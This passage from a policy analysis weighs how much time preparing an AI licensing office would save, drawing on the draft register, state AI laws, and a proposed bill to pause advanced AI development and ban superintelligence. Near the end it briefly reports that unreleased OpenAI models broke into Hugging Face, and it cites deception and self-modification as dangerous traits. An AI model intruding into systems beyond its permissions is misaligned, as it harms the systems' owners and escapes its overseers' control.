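The register has also become less complete. The agency estimated that it included 92 percent of eligible men in 2010 and less than 79 percent in 2025. Congress responded with a law that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, which requires the agency to register men automatically from federal records. The agency promised to do so by December 2026.

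The Selective Service System sent the White House a proposed rule on automatic draft registration on March 30, according to Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026). It withdrew the rule on July 23. Edward Hasbrouck, a campaigner against the draft, pointed out in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (2026) that the White House had held the rule for almost four months without acting. By mid-November the agency had neither replaced the rule nor explained how it would meet the December deadline, and men still had to register themselves, according to El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month*.

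The agency had a clear statute, an existing staff and decades of experience with the register, but eleven months later it still had no rule in force. A new licensing office would have to write much harder rules, so a deadline in its statute would not reliably predict when it could open.

### An AI licensing office in waiting

The draft machinery lasted longer than the gasoline plan partly because it had its own agency. The Selective Service System has to ask for money every year and explain how it would spend it, while the Energy Department had plenty of other work when interest in rationing faded. Congress also had to approve in advance how gasoline would be distributed, but it could put off deciding whether to draft anyone. Reagan's opposition to controls might have ended the gasoline plan even if it had had its own staff.

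For AI licensing, the register would list developers and their owners, computing sites and emergency contacts. The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement would supply some of this information. Few companies train frontier models, so the list would be cheap to maintain. It would also be quick to rebuild, so having it ready would save little time on its own.

The office could also keep application forms, a list of required tests, a scoring method and the full draft of its rules. The Energy Department took public comments on its rationing rules and finalized them before any shortage required them. An AI agency could do the same if Congress had already given it the authority. Otherwise it could only publish a draft and invite comments. Someone would have to keep all this current along with the bill's text. The tests could also decay, much as the coupons did, because a good score means very little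 once developers have trained their models on the questions.

Examiners would be the hardest part to keep ready. The draft can rely on volunteers because an ordinary citizen can judge whether a family depends on a young man. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a pathogen, and many of them work for the developers. An office could employ a permanent core of examiners and contract with on-call outside specialists. It could complete the specialists' security clearances and check their financial interests in advance, and pay them for a few weeks of practice a year. If 50 permanent staff cost $400,000 each, the core would cost $20 million a year before computing, which is less than the draft agency spends.

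The office could practice on models already on sale. With a developer's consent, the examiners could take one through a mock application every few months, from the first form to a decision and an appeal, and record how long each step took. An outside auditor should check the results, since the office would have the same reason as the draft agency to present itself as ready.

Congress could also copy the spending ban on the draft agency. It could pay for the register, rules and examiners but forbid the office to spend anything on requiring or refusing a license until a further law authorized it. That would let members who oppose licensing vote for the preparations, but the government would still have to get that law through Congress during the crisis.

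## How much time preparation saves, with and without a pause

A government that keeps a licensing bill, draft rules and a core of examiners ready still has to pass the bill. Any estimate of the time this preparation saves must therefore separate the work officials can finish early from the votes only a legislature can hold.

### Adding up the delay

The total delay is the time for drafting, plus the time for passage, plus the operational lead time. The operational part is shorter than the sum of its steps, because an agency can write rules and hire examiners at the same time. It needs both before it can decide its first application, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

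total delay = drafting + passage + the longer of rule-writing and hiring + first decisions

An existing body such as CAISI, the federal testing center, could also start drafting rules while Congress debated the bill, though it couldn't adopt them and might have to change them if members amended the text. Hiring is harder to start early because the money usually comes with the statute or later.

### How long ordinary AI laws take

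Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so the best baseline comes from two states, whose bills took an average of 277 days from introduction to signature. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 53 on January 7, 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it 265 days later, on September 29. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 289 days later, on December 19.

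Neither count measures debate alone. S.B. 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks only in July, about 12 weeks before Newsom signed it. But Wiener had already introduced a stricter bill, S.B. 1047, on February 7, 2024. Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed S.B. 53. California took 600 days from the introduction of the first bill to enact a milder law than Wiener had wanted.

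New York's legislature needed only 99 days. Governor Hochul took another 190, during which she negotiated changes to a text that both chambers had already passed. Better drafting beforehand might have avoided some of this negotiation, but she also wanted a different policy.

The two laws were probably easier to pass than a federal licensing law would be, because both are milder and Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. But state legislatures follow fixed calendars, and a bill can spend weeks waiting for a deadline, so a Congress that wanted to act could move faster than either state.

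### Why the fast cases mislead

In 1939, the British Cabinet got emergency powers two days after deciding to ask for them, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after its introduction. Some abortion bans took effect on the day of the *Dobbs* ruling, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter took two Claude models off the market within hours. Compared with 277 days, these times make it look as if preparation saves about nine months.

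But people remember the drafts that governments used. The Center for AI Policy's licensing bill never got a sponsor, the House rejected Carter's first rationing plan, and BillTrack50 lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill after its referral to committee. A fair sample would also include all the prepared texts that nobody enacted, but no one has counted them.

The fast cases also happened in emergencies, when legislators agreed on the danger. Parliament legislated quickly in 1914 even without a prepared bill, so the drafting done before 1939 saved time mainly after the vote.

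In September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bills were already written but lacked enough floor time and votes.

### Three scenarios

The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show which steps matter most. They cover the time from the day a government decides to require licenses to its first decisions on models.

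A cautious guess is that drafting a bill without preparation takes 60 days. British officials reworked the flu bill in two to eight weeks. On September 3, 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described a far-reaching AI bill as "forthcoming". Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the bill 20 days later, though their staff had presumably started work before the announcement. A shelf bill would still need about 10 days of work to update its thresholds and fix its cross-references.

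Passage takes 280 days, roughly the average of the two state laws. Rules take 360 days, twice the time the FRONTIER Act allows for its own rules, because these would be harder to write and agencies often miss such deadlines. Hiring takes 300 days. The first decisions take 60 days, the limit in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill. With full preparation, the statute lets the agency issue interim rules that it has already published for comment, and the office expands from a small standing staff.

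| Step, in days | No preparation | Shelf bill only | Shelf bill, interim rules and standing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Passage | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Rules | 360 | 360 | 15 |
| Hiring, at the same time as the rules | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| First decisions | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **760** | **710** | **380** |

In this example, the shelf bill alone saves 50 days, which is 15 percent of the statutory lead time but only 7 percent of the total. Adding interim rules and standing staff raises the saving to 380 days, half the total, but does not bring the law into force any sooner. The additional 330 days come from work that the agency would otherwise do after enactment.

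Even without a shelf bill, the government could cut the total from 760 days to 700 by starting the rules early. If an existing agency began writing them on the day the bill was introduced, they would be ready 80 days after enactment, and hiring would become the slower step. Finishing the rules even sooner would save no more time unless the office could also hire sooner.

The hiring figure may be too optimistic. If hiring took the 545 days that the Selective Service System allowed in 2012 for rebuilding its boards and offices, an unprepared licensing office would take 945 days to reach its first decisions, even if its rules were ready on time.

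A small standing staff could also delay licensing. If one application occupies ten examiners for 60 days, an office with 50 examiners could handle five at a time. Under the 2024 bill, two developers planning high-concern systems would file six applications between them before training began, so one would have to wait. Congress could reduce the load by requiring a single license for each model or by setting the threshold high enough that only a few companies apply.

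### If passage takes a week or two years

Passing a bill depends on political agreement, which drafters can't supply. The next table changes only the passage time. The Coronavirus Act took six days to pass, and California took 600 days from the introduction of S.B. 1047 to the signing of S.B. 53.

| Passage | Total with no preparation | Total with shelf bill only | Total with full preparation | Statutory time saved | Total time saved by shelf bill | Total time saved by full preparation |
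|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 486 days | 436 days | 106 days | 76% | 10% | 78% |
| 280 days | 760 days | 710 days | 380 days | 15% | 7% | 50% |
| 600 days | 1,080 days | 1,030 days | 700 days | 8% | 5% | 35% |

Full preparation saves 380 days in every row. A fully prepared government has a working regime in three and a half months if its bill passes in a week, but waits almost two years if the bill takes 600 days. That is longer than an unprepared government with a united legislature would take.

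The top row probably overstates the value of the shelf bill, because lawyers would also draft faster in a crisis. If they could write a licensing bill in 14 days and update an old one in three, the shelf bill would save 11 days instead of 50. Hiring would speed up too, since developers might lend examiners and Congress would spend freely. Full preparation would therefore save less than 380 days, but probably still months, because rules and testing methods are difficult to improvise.

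Preparation can also change how long a bill takes to pass, which the table doesn't include. To prepare the flu bill, British departments had to settle in advance who needed which powers. If similar work shortened passage by a quarter, it would save 70 days, more than having the text ready would save. But a finished text can also slow a bill down because opponents can see exactly what they would lose, as members of Congress could with the rationing plan in 1979. Nobody can know beforehand which effect will be stronger for AI.

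None of the totals include delays from lawsuits. If a judge suspended the law for six months, that would cancel about half the time saved by full preparation. Drafters may therefore use their time better by having lawyers test the bill beforehand, as Mark and Scher did for AI approval laws in general, than by editing it again.

### When the hard questions come after enactment

The 360 days allowed for rules could be far too short. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents gave the responsible agency 24 months to propose rules and another 18 to finish them, three and a half years in total. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the definitions were still unsettled four years after the vote.

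If licensing rules took four years, the unprepared government in the first table would wait about 1,860 days. Full preparation would save roughly 80 percent of that time instead of half, provided the agency had already settled the definitions.

That is a large assumption. Definitions can stay open because officials haven't got to them, or because companies and experts disagree about what they should be. Preparation solves the first problem, but it can only expose the disagreements earlier, when officials have time to argue and nobody has much reason to compromise. Interim rules help somewhat, since an agency can adopt a rough definition for a year and then replace it. But a rough definition does more harm in a licensing rule, where it can keep a harmless model off the market, than in a reporting rule, where it creates some paperwork for companies.

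### A bill that would pause development first

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, released on September 23, 2026, would instead stop advanced AI development as soon as it became law and let it resume once a regulator was ready. The bill would also ban artificial superintelligence permanently.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the temporary pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same level. Northlake's hypothetical model, with 5 × 10^24 operations, could go ahead unless another part of the bill applied to it. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

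The scope of the permanent ban is harder to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A developer might argue that its model falls short of the press release's wording, but would find that much harder to argue under the summary's. Under either wording, a system also counts as superintelligence if it has the capabilities to disempower humanity.

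The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. An ordinary chatbot meets the deception criterion, since it can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Regulators would have to narrow that definition or treat many models already on sale as banned.

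A new cabinet department would run the regime. Companies would submit plans before development and need the department's approval before public deployment. According to Stan, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter, a form of license. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. Individuals who violate the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorization to operate.

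### What ends the pause

According to Stan, the pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sanders and Casar's summary requires the regulator to be "up and running", with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The difference could matter in court, because hardly any agency is ever fully staffed, but an office can be up and running with vacancies, as the Selective Service System is.

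Neither description sets a date. Under the assumptions in the first table, the pause would last at least 360 days while the department hired staff and wrote its rules, and developers would then wait another 60 days for the first approvals. A new department would probably need longer than the single office in that example, and the Senate would first have to confirm its secretary.

The moratorium in an earlier Sanders bill would have been even harder to end. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacted AI safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause keeping the moratorium in place until a later law "expressly terminates" it. Opponents of AI could then preserve the moratorium by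 blocking that law. The September bill avoids this problem by letting the regulator end the pause when it finishes its work.

But officials would control how quickly that happened. A president who disliked AI could leave posts empty, and one who wanted development to resume could fill them quickly and issue minimal rules. President Trump would have good reason to speed things up. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The drafters could define readiness more exactly, for example as a minimum number of cleared examiners and final rules on a list of subjects, and give a court a short deadline to settle any dispute.

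### The argument over pausing

The bill's strength is that nobody could train or release an unlicensed frontier model while the department was being built. If the law let development continue, developers could release several generations of models before the first license decision, and the regulator could not recall any whose weights were public. If the danger was serious enough for Congress to require licensing, it's odd to leave it uncontrolled for the next 420 days. Casar also rejected relying on the companies' own commitments, which depend on how much risk each is willing to accept.

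A pause also changes what developers want from the regulator. If the law lets them continue until the regulator is ready, they gain from every delay in its funding and rules. A pause would make them lose money every day, so they would probably lobby for the regulator's budget and lend it experts. One risk is that they would also press it to approve models before it was ready.

The cost to the hypothetical Northlake depends on what it does with its chips. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for a training run and can't cancel the lease. It would spend $4.8 million a day, or about $2 billion over 420 days. Its loss on the lease would be lower if it used some of the chips to serve existing customers or train models below the threshold. It would also lose income from the delayed model, and that loss could be far larger. The public would go without whatever benefits the model brought,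 and Casar himself spoke of medical breakthroughs.

Foreign competition is the most common objection. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would take effect even if neither had worked yet. If American developers led their nearest foreign rivals by six months and the rivals kept up their pace, a 420-day pause would turn that lead into a deficit of about eight months.

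That calculation assumes that the rivals would progress as fast on their own. Some of them train on American models' answers or copy published American methods, and would slow down if the Americans stopped. How much they would slow is uncertain, and a government with its own research program might speed up instead. The objection also carries less weight for anyone who thinks, as the bill's sponsors do, that any country that builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk. But they would still have to explain how an American pause makes a foreign government less likely to build it.

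Some people who take the danger seriously also object. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. These objections concern the ban at least as much as the pause, and Congress could enact a pause without the ban.

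Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary, questions whether the government could run such a department competently and warns that politicians might misuse it. Its examples of incompetence, the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak, are weak evidence about AI, as the article partly acknowledges. The worry about politics is better founded, because under a pause a biased official could harm a developer just by taking longer over its application than over a rival's.

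A pause could also delay the bill's passage. The bill faced "long odds" even before the election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won Congress. Democrats did win, but even if they all voted for the bill, they would still need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Such a severe pause makes those votes harder to win. If it delayed passage by six months, development would continue for those six months with neither licensing nor a pause. Developers might also speed up their releases before the law passed.

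### A short interim prohibition

Full preparation cuts the operational lead time in the first table from 420 days to 90. A prohibition covering those 90 days would cost Northlake about $430 million in rent on idle chips, compared with $2 billion, and would halve an American lead of six months instead of eliminating it. A government that had prepared could close the gap after enactment without stopping the industry for more than a year.

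Congress could therefore forbid new frontier releases for 90 days after enactment, or until the office opened if that came sooner. Models already on sale would stay available unless an emergency order applied to them. To discourage developers from rushing to release models during the debate, the law could also require them to apply for a license for any model released after the bill was introduced.

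It is less clear whether the prohibition should cover training. A ban on releases alone is easier to enforce and lets developers keep using their chips, so it would cost Northlake much less than $430 million. But one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and thieves can steal a model before anyone sells it. A compromise would let training runs continue under security rules and monitoring but forbid developers to start larger ones. Inspectors would have to check compliance with the limits from the first day, so this option needs more standing staff than a ban on releases.

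It is harder to decide what happens if the office isn't ready on day 90. If the prohibition continues automatically, it becomes the open-ended pause that critics fear, but if it lapses, a slow or hostile administration can defeat licensing by doing nothing. The statute could instead give a provisional license to any developer that had filed a complete application and given examiners access to its model. Officials could still stop a model with an emergency order, but they would have to give reasons. Congress could extend the prohibition once, for perhaps 60 days, by a recorded vote.

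A provisional license protects less than a full one, because a dangerous model might go on sale before testing is finished. People who think a single such release could be catastrophic will prefer the longer pause, whatever its drawbacks. If the danger seems serious but still some way off, there is less reason to stop development at all and more reason to pay for the examiners now.
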